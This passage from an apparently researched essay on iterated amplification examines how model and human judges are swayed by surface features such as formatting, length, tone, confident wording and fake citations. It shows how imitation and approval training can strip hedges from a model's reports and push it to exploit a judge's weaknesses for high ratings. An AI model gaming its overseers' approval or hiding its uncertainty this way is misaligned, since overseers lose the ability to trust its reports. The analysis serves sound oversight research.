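These results seem to conflict with an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than both the model alone and unaided people. When Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts, they found that on the factual questions, people who ended up right had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who ended up wrong (5.6). This is consistent with a strategy in which people give their own answer when they know it and otherwise go along with the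 model. That strategy can do better than either partner alone even if people can't spot the model's mistakes, but it stops being useful when the model knows everything the person knows.

The study did not vary how the answers were worded, so its results are more about trust in a model's record than about style. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) examines wording. It found that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, used moderate or strong expressions of certainty in 96% of its English answers, while most of its expressions of certainty in Japanese were hedges. It also measured how much native speakers relied on answers worded with different degrees of certainty, and this varied by language too. A parent that interprets "probably" the same way in every language may therefore trust a report too much in one language and too little in another.

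### What sways model judges

In iterated amplification, a model soon takes over from the human parent. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models as judges on pairs of answers with the same content. In some pairs, one answer was in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold type, and the other was in plain prose. In others, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge would call each pair a tie. The score for each feature, markdown or padding, is the share of verdicts for the answer that has it minus the share for the answer that doesn't. A score of +1 means the judge always prefers the answer with the feature, and −1 means it always prefers the one without.

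| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

If there are no ties, +0.76 means that the markdown version wins 88% of the time. Claude's slight preference for short answers may be chance because length was tested on 50 pairs, but the preferences for formatting are too large to be chance. To see whether markdown is just easier to read, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to say much about humans in general, but a model parent may well favor markdown more than the human it replaced.

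*MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, also found that both model and human judges favoured longer responses, the models by 17.3% and the humans by 12.9%. These were ordinary responses rather than padded copies, so some of the longer ones may have been better.

By April 2026 the models in Soumik's experiment were no longer new. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Each judge compared a better answer with a worse one, then again after a single change, such as padding or an invented citation. Its instructions were to ignore length and order.

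A judge may also change its verdict when it sees exactly the same prompt twice. The researchers therefore subtracted those changes:

E = CR − RR,

where CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is repeated and RR is the share that stay the same when it is altered. If 98% of verdicts survive repetition and 88% survive padding, E is 10 points.

Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 of the 2026 judges' verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for the two older judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding, but all five newer judges marked down the better answer when it was padded. Averaged over the tests, E was 8.7 points for GPT-4o and between 8.6 and 11.3 for the 2026 judges. Newer judges are therefore about as easy to sway as GPT-4o was, though by different features.

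Tone had the largest effect on the typed decision models. When the better answer took on a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 judges that write text reacted similarly. Both answers in these pairs reached the correct result and differed only in clarity and coherence, so the drop does not show that the judges lost the ability to tell right from wrong. An angry rewrite may also be less clear, so preferring the calm answer may be reasonable. Marking down padding may be reasonable for the same reason. Still, a parent can reject a correct sub-answer in favor of a slightly worse one because of tone.

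Invented citations made judges less likely to choose an answer, although an earlier benchmark had found the opposite. The typical typed decision model was right 66% of the time without a citation. Its accuracy rose to 81% when the fake citation was attached to the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was attached to the better one. Some of the citations were absurd, such as one that had Nelson Mandela commenting on a bird that leaves its nest, and marking an answer down for that is arguably correct. Nobody has yet repeated the test with real sources, so the results do not show how a parent would treat a child that cites actual log entries.

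A typed decision model costs about a thirty-seventh as much per judgment as a 2026 judge that writes text, which is a large saving in a tree with tens of thousands of nodes. But typed decision models are easier to sway. When an added sentence said that most people preferred the worse answer, the text-writing model Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while two typed decision models built on it changed 26 and 27.

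The probability a judge assigns to its verdict partly indicates whether a surface change would flip it. In most tests, surface changes flipped 30% of verdicts given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. A parent could send uncertain cases for a closer look, but this would miss some errors, because an emotional tone or a citation on the better answer also flipped confident verdicts.

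Not every study finds a strong effect of length. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), the correlation between an answer's length and its score was at most 0.15, so length accounts for at most about 2% of the variation in scores. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the specialised models but did not score higher for their length. *Play Favorites* (2025) did find that model judges give longer answers higher scores. It also found that judges still prefer answers from their own model family after correcting for length.

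A judge can also be less accurate on longer answers without favouring them. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted answers into four groups by length and measured how often four recent models judged them correctly. Accuracy generally fell as answers got longer on three of the six datasets but not on the other three, so a parent cannot assume that a short report is easier to judge.

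Breaking the judgment into parts, as Ought did with its human judges, has so far helped model judges little. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of having a model grade essays, biology answers and responses to harmful requests. A single rubric for the whole answer cut the error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders, and in a small pilot it did at least as well as non-expert humans. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did consistently worse than the simpler methods. Lukassen and colleagues asked typed decision models about each criterion separately and also found little difference in bias. But neither study gave the grader new information when it split the task, whereas a parent in a tree can ask a child to look something up.

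### Models that coordinate other models

Software that assigns tasks to several AI agents already puts models in a position close to a parent's. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a coordinating model kept acting on a sub-agent's safety claims even though the evidence from the run contradicted them.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) gives a schematic example of a much simpler failure, in which a coordinating program treats the word "COMPLETE" in a sub-agent's output as a sign that the task is finished. The word shows only that the sub-agent reported finishing, not that the work is good. Here the program relies only on a surface feature, and no model has to misjudge anything, since a programmer can write the check into the software.

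A coordinator can also use checks that do not depend on how a report reads. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a design in which the plan lists checks for every subtask before the work begins. Some are short Python programs, and others are questions that a language model answers about the output. A result fails if it fails any check, and the reasons for the failure guide the next attempt. For the routers, a program could compare each firmware version with a list of safe ones, and the report's fluency would not affect the comparison. But a model asked whether the inspection was thorough may be swayed by the same features as any other judge.

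### When the surface is a fair guide

Judging by surface features is not necessarily a mistake. Soumik also gave the five judges 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. The longer answer was better, and the judges chose it 88% to 100% of the time. Preferring length is sensible if most short answers are missing something, but not if most long answers are padded.

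*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that compare pairs of answers to questions about images. The models tended to prefer the more informative answer. That answer was the wrong choice in 32% of the original pairs, and the models judged correctly more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy dropped to slightly above chance. A judge that ignored the image and always chose the more informative answer would score 68% on the original pairs and 50% on the new mix, so the models may have been doing little more than that.

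Trust in a source can be rational for the same reason. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment did no better with twenty minutes of research per question than they would have by accepting everything the model wrote. If a parent has many sub-answers to judge and only one in four is wrong, deferring may be the best use of her time. But she will then accept every error, so deferring won't work in a tree that needs all forty router reports to be right.

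Confident wording from current models is a less reliable guide than completeness. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) concludes that phrases such as "I am fairly certain" do not dependably reflect a model's accuracy. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) finds that the same phrase accompanies quite different levels of internal confidence on different sets of questions, often depending on their difficulty. A parent that has learned how far to trust "almost certainly" in reports about routers therefore can't assume it should trust the phrase equally in reports about how attacks might interact.

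A parent can estimate how often confident answers are wrong by checking a few in full. If she opens the files behind twenty confident router reports and finds that two of the reports are wrong, she has a rough error rate for the rest and can decide whether confidence is a good enough sign for her purpose. The estimate stays useful as long as the children keep writing the same way.

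## What training by imitation does to surface features

An error rate from spot checks goes out of date once training changes X, the model that writes the reports. Imitation training changes X only through the answers that the amplified system wrote.

### The imitation loss

Researchers usually call imitation training of a language model supervised fine-tuning. For a set D of questions Q with recorded answers A, *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) gives its loss as

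L(θ) = average over (Q, A) in D of −log p(A | Q),

where θ stands for X's parameters and p(A | Q) is the probability that X, with those parameters, gives the recorded answer. Training adjusts θ to lower this number, which makes the recorded answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, training raises

J(θ) = average over Q, and over the answers a that X gives to Q, of r(Q, a).

Here a is X's own attempt and r is its score. If r is a parent's rating, her preference for confident wording affects training through r. The imitation loss contains neither a nor r.

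*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) shows that the model with the lowest possible imitation loss gives each answer exactly as often as it occurs in the training data. If 30 of every 100 recorded answers about routers sound confident, a perfect copy sounds confident 30% of the time, whether or not parents prefer confident answers. Perfect imitation therefore adds no pressure toward the surface features parents prefer, and HCH, its ideal endpoint, has no such pressure either.

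Parents influence the data, since they write it. A parent who believes a fluent but wrong report repeats the mistake in her own answer, and X learns it. But X does not become more fluent as a result of the report's fluency having persuaded her.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues used this loss on five toy tasks. In each, X received a large set of facts and answered questions about it. In one task, the facts described a permutation σ, a rule for rearranging 64 items, and X had to say where an item ends up after many applications of the rule. In the other four, X had to find the value of a variable in a chain of 64 definitions, the sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern, the distance between two points in a network, and the root of the tree that contains a given point.

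To find where item x goes after six applications, the parent asks where x goes after three, gets back an item y, and then asks where y goes after three more. If a question needs only one fact, such as where one application sends x, the parent gets the correct answer directly instead of asking X.

The hand-coded parent answered questions throughout, because the model that stood in for it had to adjust as X's sub-answers changed. No step graded X's attempts or discarded answers that a parent judged poor. Problems started with 8 items and grew towards 64 as X's accuracy at predicting its training answers reached 85%.

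X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. The researchers consulted the hand-coded parent between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, whereas training directly on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. This is good evidence that imitation can spread correct answers through a tree without an answer key.

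The experiment could not have shown anything about style, because its answers are too short to have any. The permutation task names each item with two letters between a and h. If a child returns "cf" when the right answer is "ce", the wrong answer looks just as good as the right one. The only way to express doubt is a question mark, which the parent returns when its sub-answers are inconsistent or inconclusive.

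The hand-coded parent is also hard to fool. In the network task, it asks a child for the first step on the route and then tests whether that step is linked to the starting point. If it isn't, the parent returns a question mark instead of a distance. Most parents would find it harder to check a claim like "the routers are safe".

### Copying the style without the substance

Perfect imitation requires a model that can do what the amplified system does. A model too weak for that may still be able to copy how the answers sound.

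Leo Gao's post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) explains how this happens. "Behavior cloning" is another name for plain imitation, and a model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a demonstrator can see something that the model cannot. In a tree, this could be the sub-answers s, which the parent reads before writing A. X has to produce A from Q alone, so the best it can do is

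p(A | Q) = Σ p(A | Q, s) p(s | Q),

summed over all possible sub-answers. This amounts to guessing the sub-answers and then writing as confidently as if it had read them. Gao's post adds that the model need not be missing any facts. A model that is worse than the demonstrator at mental arithmetic has the same problem even if both see the same numbers.

Suppose one router in ten is unsafe, and the amplified system always correctly identifies which ones are. It writes either "definitely safe" or "definitely unsafe". X can read the same configuration files but can't interpret them, so it minimizes its loss by writing "definitely safe" nine times in ten and "definitely unsafe" otherwise, more or less at random. It will be right 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. The amplified system's confident reports were always right, but 18% of X's are wrong, even though they use the same wording.

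An honest X might write "probably safe, but I could not interpret the file", but training removes that sentence because it never occurs in the training data. If X hedged half of its answers and kept the nine-to-one split in the rest, its loss would rise from about 0.33 to 1.02. Confident wording replaces the hedge here even if every parent would have preferred it hedged.

The best-known measurements are from 2023, when many developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters this way and compared their style with ChatGPT's. They also compared two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, to see how close a copy could reasonably get. Amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

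| Feature | Before training | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The imitation models learned to sound like ChatGPT without gaining its knowledge. Crowd workers rated about 70% of their answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On a test of factual questions, however, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 17% to 10% after training and the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The researchers attribute the drop to a mismatch between the chatty training data and the test's short-answer format, so it may overstate the damage.

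The two models did much better after narrow training on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test, when their scores rose to 22% and 27%. A designer whose training questions include many about routers can therefore expect X to pick up some substance as well as the tone.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to amplification, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees extra material such as a worked solution, much as a parent sees sub-answers. The student writes an answer that ends with a confidence score, and training moves the student's probability for each word towards the teacher's. This differs from plain imitation, in which the student learns from text the teacher wrote.

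In one test with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, imitation training raised average confidence from 97.1% to 99.6% and accuracy from 64.7% to 67.6%. The chance that a right answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one fell from 39.6% to 8.5%, because the model gave nearly every answer the same score. This was the worst result in four tests of the training method, and the measure improved in two of the others. The paper also claims that training widens the gap between confidence and accuracy, but its table shows the gap narrowing in every case because accuracy rose more than confidence. Training the student model to copy the confidence score does seem to have caused the worst result. When the researchers replaced that score with the student's own success rate over repeated attempts, the chance of a right answer scoring higher rose from 8.5% to 55.5%, with no loss of accuracy.

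Other experiments find that students copy whatever confidence they train on. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher that was 74.5% confident and 44.7% accurate produced a student that was 48% confident and 26.6% accurate. Another student trained on estimates from a probe, a small classifier that reads the teacher's internal activity. Its confidence of 35.5% was much closer to its accuracy of 29.4%. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) similarly found that students trained on a model's stated confidence reproduced it, even where it was far from a probe's estimate.

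Copying doesn't always produce overconfidence. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained students on only the teacher's top choice for each next word. Students of small teachers were overconfident, but students of larger teachers were underconfident when confidence was low.

Length can lose its meaning in a similar way. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people needed for the same problems. The correlation was 0.64 for the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Six student models averaged 0.53 before they were trained on the teacher's reasoning and 0.34 afterward. Hu and colleagues suggest that the training loss is partly responsible, because it weighs every word equally, whether filler or a crucial step. The length of a student's reasoning could therefore be a weaker sign to a parent of how hard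 the question was.

The students' average accuracy nevertheless rose from 85.7% to 90.0%, so they had copied something useful along with the length. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a student reproduced DeepSeek-R1's characteristic words, including its logical connectives, and suggested that this style of reasoning is probably more effective in itself. Style and substance are harder to separate in reasoning than in a report that merely includes the word "definitely".

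Factual detail is riskier to copy. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter student that learned to write summaries as specific as its teacher's, but made things up when the article was short. According to *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), models are slow to learn training examples that contain facts new to them, and they make up more as they learn more of these examples. A child that has learned to name firmware versions may name one even when it has no basis for doing so.

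Developers could easily miss these losses. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) criticizes the fact that most evaluations check the student on one main measure, on the assumption that everything else carried over. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that hardly anyone has tested whether small models that carry out long tasks keep their teacher's calibration. A question-answering tree depends on such models.

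### When the overseer outgrows the model

Christiano has worried about a more general version of this problem. According to Wei Dai's summary of an email discussion, Christiano thought imitation would run into serious trouble once amplification made the overseer more capable than any model of the type being trained could be. Getting as close as possible to HCH would then give good results only with a rather sophisticated notion of "close".

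In the router example, the loss rates an X that guesses confidently as closer to the amplified system than one that admits it can't interpret the file, though the second is more useful to a parent. Wei Dai included this worry in his explanation of why Christiano and Ought moved from imitation towards approval training.

Wei Dai suggested that the overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child, then make them gradually harder and back off when X stopped learning. He did not get a reply on this point. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) similarly proposes restricting training answers to facts the model already knows, so that training does less to encourage guessing. In a tree, the simplified answer might be "I can't tell from this file", which X could copy honestly. But the overseer would have to know what X can't do, and X's abilities change every round.

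Gao argues that reinforcement learning has an advantage over imitation, because a model that is consistently overconfident earns less reward and therefore learns to be calibrated. This works if the reward depends on whether the answer is right, but a parent who believes an answer because it sounds confident will reward overconfidence.

### Keeping only the answers a parent accepted

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, lists two common ways to build training data: collecting successful runs by a stronger model, and repeatedly fine-tuning a model on data it produced itself. With either method, developers may choose which outputs to keep and then train on them with the ordinary imitation loss.

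If a parent accepts sub-answers based on her impression of them, the training data reflects her taste. Suppose she receives 100 equally accurate router reports, half confident and half hedged. If she accepts 90% of the confident ones and 60% of the hedged ones, she keeps 45 and 30. X trains on those 75 and learns to sound confident 60% of the time instead of 50%.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) writes training on filtered data as maximizing

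Σ μ(a) R(a) log p(a),

where μ(a) is how often answer a occurs before filtering and R(a) is its reward, with the sum restricted to answers whose reward is positive. Plain imitation is the case in which every reward is 1 and the data do not depend on the model. With a filter, R is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest. If X itself wrote the candidates, the first training step is on average the same, up to scale, as the approval update score(a) × ∇ log p(a) with scores of 1 and 0. "Imitating the accepted answers" is therefore approval training with a two-point scale.

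The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) classes keeping the best-scoring demonstrations and then imitating them as "reinforcement learning via supervised learning". The update that William_S called imitation and Shah described as reinforcement learning by random search also fits this description, because X trains on the highest-rated answer found. A parent who uses best-of-n also filters answers before any training starts, and X then learns to imitate the result.

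The effect of a filter depends on what it checks. A program that checks firmware versions, for example, favours correct reports. Even so, Zhang and colleagues argue that a student trained only on successes learns their assertive style and becomes too optimistic about its own chances of success. A developer who discards failed runs before training X should therefore not expect X's "definitely" to be reliable.

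### Imitating through a judge

In the comments on William_S's post, Christiano said that by "imitation learning" he normally means something other than the plain method. He included inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning, and training with the objective of a generative adversarial network, although he also expected to start from a model trained by the plain method. Shah said he had used the term for both the general problem and the plain method. The claim that imitation adds no pressure is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the algorithm.

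A generative adversarial network trains two models against each other. The discriminator learns to tell the amplified system's answers from X's, and X learns to write answers that the discriminator mistakes for the real thing. An ideal discriminator would put the probability that an answer a is real at

D(a) = p_Amp(a) / (p_Amp(a) + p_X(a)),

where the two terms are the probabilities that the amplified system and X give that answer. When X matches the amplified system exactly, D is one half for every answer and X has nothing more to gain. The ideal endpoint is thus the same as for the plain loss.

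During training, a discriminator scores X's attempts. A discriminator that can't interpret configuration files can't distinguish a correct "definitely safe" from a guess, but it will detect a hedge at once, because the amplified system never hedges. X therefore gets better scores by dropping the hedge than by getting better at routers. But if X became more emphatic than the amplified system, a discriminator that was still learning would detect that too.

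Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward that would make the demonstrations good choices, then trains X to maximize it. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) does this for language models, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. Length may raise the learned reward simply because the amplified system's good answers were long. If the developer stops updating the reward but keeps training X, X can keep raising its score by writing longer answers. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites findings that language models trained on a learned reward inflate the length of their answers in this way.

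Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that the plain imitation loss is a special case of a form of inverse reinforcement learning, so a fine-tuned model implicitly contains a reward for every word. They then extracted this reward and trained models on it, which improved the models' scores on tests of instruction-following. During imitation, the reward only describes what the model learned from the demonstrations. X's own attempts start to receive scores when X is trained on the extracted reward. A developer who stops before then has not trained X against a judge, even though the result seems to blur the line between plain imitation and these methods.

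### Telling lost information from pressure

If every parent came to prefer hedged reports but kept writing the same answers, the training data under the plain loss would not change, and neither would X. A weak X would still write "definitely safe" about files it can't interpret. Its confident errors are therefore a loss of information, because "definitely safe" no longer conveys what it did when the amplified system wrote it. A more capable X would make fewer of these errors.

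With a filter, the same change in the parents' taste would let different reports through, and X would learn to hedge more, so the filter puts pressure on X's style whatever the training step is called. A discriminator would not respond to the parents' new preference, but it would replace the parent as judge and still put pressure on whichever features of X's style it can detect. That pressure would push X to resemble the amplified system rather than to please anyone.

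A parent who sees only the reports could not tell these cases apart, because in all of them she may find that confident reports are wrong more often than before. To find the cause, she would have to know who or what chose the answers X learned from.

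## How training on a parent's approval rewards surface features

In approval training, X learns from the parent's ratings, so anything that raises a rating becomes more common in X's answers, including wording that the parent likes for no good reason.

Developers already train models in similar ways. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) work on "fuzzy" subjects, where experts can judge answers well but have time to judge only a few. Their method repeatedly optimizes a model against a proxy reward.

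### The tree that maximizes approval

Christiano called the ideal version of approval training max-HCH. It uses a learning algorithm to pick the answer that a human rates highest, and the human may consult max-HCH before rating. The imitation version instead predicts what the human would say after consulting it, and returns that prediction as its answer.

Neither system can be more capable than the algorithm inside it, and Christiano guessed that the maximizer would come closer to that limit. Suppose A can spot a fault in a router's configuration file that no human in the tree would have found. Training gives a predictor no reason to report the fault, since the human wouldn't have reported it. A maximizer is rewarded for reporting it, as long as the parent judging the report can recognise a good one. But A may also find a description of the routers that impresses her more than any honest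 report, and the maximizer would be rewarded for that too, even though she would never have written it.

Hubinger warns against assuming that approval training produces a model that gives the answer HCH would most approve of, because the humans in his alternating tree consult models rather than other humans. A parent who wants to know whether a report covered the passwords asks a child model, which learned to give answers that an earlier parent rated highly. Hubinger thinks it extremely likely that models can game human approval, because people do it all the time, and he concludes that this tree is not safe.

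He also doubts that having the human rate X's answer by its distance from her own would help. She still has to read X's answer, which may change how she thinks about the rating. If she wrote "probably secure" and X wrote "secure", she has to decide how much the difference matters, and she may conclude from reading the rest of X's report that it doesn't.

A designer could get closer to HCH's approval by first training a model to imitate HCH and then training a second to maximize the first one's approval. Hubinger mentions this option but prefers to work on plain imitation first. William_S thought approval training could be safe at its optimum too, but said he had not yet given a full argument for it.

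### Two updates that approach the same answer

William_S compared two ways to train X on a question Q. Let p(a) be the probability that X gives answer a, and let r(a) be the amplified system's reply to "How good is answer a to question Q?" In William_S's first update, X searches and then imitates the result:

1. Take X's own answer to Q and call it a*.
2. Draw another answer a from D, the set of all permitted answers. If r(a) is higher than r(a*), make a the new a*.
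3. After a chosen number of draws, adjust X's parameters in the direction ∇p(a*).

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest, so the last step makes a* more likely.

The second update, r(a) × ∇ log p(a), is the usual one for approval training. It comes from REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for rewards with no differentiable formula. Because ∇ log p(a) equals ∇p(a) / p(a), a rare answer gets a larger update when it is sampled, which compensates for how rarely that happens.

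With enough draws, the search in the first update will almost certainly find the highest-rated answer. If each draw finds it with probability q, the probability that all n draws miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. X then trains on that answer until it gives only that answer.

For REINFORCE, one can average the update over all the answers X might give:

Σ p(a) r(a) ∇ log p(a) = Σ r(a) ∇p(a) = ∇ Σ p(a) r(a).

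The last sum is the average rating of X's answers, so on average REINFORCE moves X towards a higher average rating. No mixture of answers has a higher average rating than its top-rated answer, so if the ratings stay fixed and nothing else limits training, X ends up always giving the top-rated answer.

William_S made this claim only for a perfect distillation algorithm with unlimited computation. In practice, he expected the first update to be faster when human demonstrations give X a good start, because X then has less to learn on its own. REINFORCE might be faster when the demonstrations are poor or hard to reproduce exactly.

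The calculation also shows that even a slight preference can take over X's style. Suppose two router reports are equally accurate, but the parent rates the tidy one 8 and the plain one 7.9. In a simple model where X has one adjustable number for each answer, the number for answer a changes on average in proportion to

p(a) × (r(a) − r̄),

where r̄ is the current average rating. If X starts by giving each report half of the time, r̄ is 7.95, so the tidy report gains and the plain one loses. This continues until the plain report has all but disappeared. The same would happen if the ratings were 8 and 6, only about twenty times as fast at the start.

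Wei Dai and Shah both rejected the claim that the first update is imitation, but for different reasons. Wei Dai pointed out that the amplified system might deliberately limit its search for safety, and that a model imitating it should then give the result of that limited search, but William_S's procedure looks for the top-rated answer regardless. Shah noted that replacing the rating with any other reward turns the procedure into an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. Hubinger agreed with them and classes both updates as approval training.

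### One rating for every word

Shah also asked why designers would need reinforcement learning at all, since X gets its rating immediately and the usual difficulty in reinforcement learning is working out which of many actions led to a later reward. Christiano replied that X still has to produce its answer one word at a time. In Shah's restatement, each word is an action, and only the last one gets a reward, which is the rating for the whole answer.

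The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. When a report gets a rating of 8, basic REINFORCE therefore scales the update for "definitely" by the same factor as the update for the correct firmware version. But that firmware version is right for only a few routers, while "definitely" fits into almost any report, so the updates that favor it can add up across thousands of questions.

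Christiano mentioned that the algorithm also needs a baseline, an estimate of the rating that the designer subtracts from the actual rating. With a baseline of 7, a rating of 8 makes an answer more likely and a rating of 6 makes it less likely. The baseline makes training less noisy but doesn't change its average direction. If parents give higher ratings to reports that include "definitely", a better baseline will only help X learn to use the word sooner.

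William_S wanted to train the judge's sources of information in the same way. In his example, a model rates moves in an Atari game and asks a child for the most useful information about what each move would lead to. Training could then teach the child to maximize the answer to "How useful is this information?" A judge could also ask for an explanation of a rating, and the explanations could be trained to score well too.

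William_S saw this as a way for the judge to improve, and it would be if parents could recognise useful information. But if a parent asks a child whether a router report is thorough and can't check the reply, her ratings may train both the report and the reply to sound more thorough than they are.

### How confidence loses its meaning

Suppose X answers 100 questions and gets 70 of them right. At first it tends to hedge when it is unsure:

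| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds confident | 56 | 9 |
| Hedges | 14 | 21 |

Of the 65 confident answers, 56 (86%) are right, compared with only 40% of the 35 hedged answers. A parent who cannot check the content therefore has good reason to trust the confident answers more and rate them higher.

If X trains on those ratings, the easiest way for it to improve its score may be to stop hedging. Suppose it learns to sound confident every time and nothing else changes. A confident answer is then right 70% of the time, which the parent would have known without reading it, and the parent no longer has the hedging that had marked 21 of the 30 errors.

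Before training, a parent with time to check 35 answers could check the hedged ones and catch 21 errors. After training, she has to pick 35 at random and will catch about ten. If she checks nothing and acts only on confident answers, she acts on 9 errors before training and 30 after it. She may not notice the change for some time. If she still believes that 86% of confident answers are right, she expects about 14 errors rather than 30.

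In this example, X is as accurate as before. It may still be able to distinguish its doubtful answers from the rest, but its wording no longer marks them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure causal Goodhart. X's uncertainty used to cause both the hedges and many of the errors, and training removed the hedges without reducing the uncertainty.

The 86% described how X wrote before training, so the parent was right to use it when reading those answers. The mistake, whether the parent's or the designer's, was to reward X on the same basis, since X can change its tone much more easily than its accuracy.

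Comparing answers doesn't avoid the problem. In the setup that Christiano describes as the default for approval training, X gives two answers to the same question and the human decides which is better, with the help of sub-questions. If the human can't tell which is right, a hedged answer will usually lose to a confident one. Once all of X's answers sound confident, tone no longer gives any of them an advantage, but hedging doesn't return because a hedged answer would still lose.

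### Whether the answers also get worse

In that example, confidence became less informative but accuracy did not fall. Approval training can also make answers better or worse, depending on what it takes to make them look good.

Suppose the parent gives each answer the score

score = 0.6 × quality + 0.8 × polish.

Quality and polish vary independently across answers, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The parent gives polish slightly more weight (0.8) than quality (0.6), perhaps because polish is easier to see. The score also has a standard deviation of 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

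If she draws 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, its score will average 1.77. Its expected quality is 0.6 × 1.77 = 1.06 and its expected polish is 0.8 × 1.77 = 1.41. Both are well above average, so a model that learned to write like the selected answers would improve at both. If she could select by quality alone, the expected quality would be 1.77. She loses 40% of the possible gain in quality because she also rewards polish, but she still does much better than by picking at random.

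Now suppose instead that quality and polish compete for the same limited effort, so that

quality² + polish² = 1.

An answer optimized only for quality has a quality of 1, no polish and a score of 0.6. Only an answer with a quality of 0.6 and a polish of 0.8 gets the highest possible score, which is 1. If X maximizes the score, its answers will have 60% of the quality they could have had.

Whether this is a decline depends on where X started. If X put all its effort into quality, its quality falls from 1 to 0.6 while its score rises from 0.6 to 1, so the parent sees only improvement. If X started with all polish and no quality, its quality rises from 0 to 0.6. If X wasn't yet using all of its effort, it can improve both quality and polish until it does.

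Whether more polish lowers quality depends on the point that X has reached. Adding headings to a report on forty routers takes almost no time. Reworking it into a neat table may take several of the fifteen minutes that Ought allows each node, which the child could have spent on the passwords. A cap on the length of a model's answer or the number of its sub-questions could have the same effect as this time limit.

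Quality and appearance sometimes conflict no matter how much effort the child makes. A child that has not checked the passwords should say so, but its report will then look less complete. Rewarding confidence and apparent completeness is therefore more likely to lower quality than rewarding tidy headings, at least when the child's work has gaps.

The weight on quality also matters. If the parent could not see quality at all, quality would have a weight of 0 and polish a weight of 1. In the first version, the highest-scoring of 16 answers would then be no better than average in quality. In the second, the highest-scoring answer would have no quality at all. A parent who can't interpret configuration files is nearly in this position when she reads about routers.

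### Answers that exploit the judge

Both versions assume that the score remains the same mixture of quality and polish however hard X works to raise it. Wei Dai doubted that this would hold in a long training run. If a weakness in the judge lets a bad answer get a very high rating, X will probably produce such an answer at some point. The update then makes that answer more likely, and each time X repeats it, another high rating reinforces it. Eventually X may give it most of the time.

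Suppose X initially gives a particular exploit once in a million answers. The chance that the exploit appears at least once is about 63% after a million answers and 95% after three million. If each further stretch of training then doubles the exploit's odds, twenty stretches are enough to raise its frequency from one in a million to one in two.

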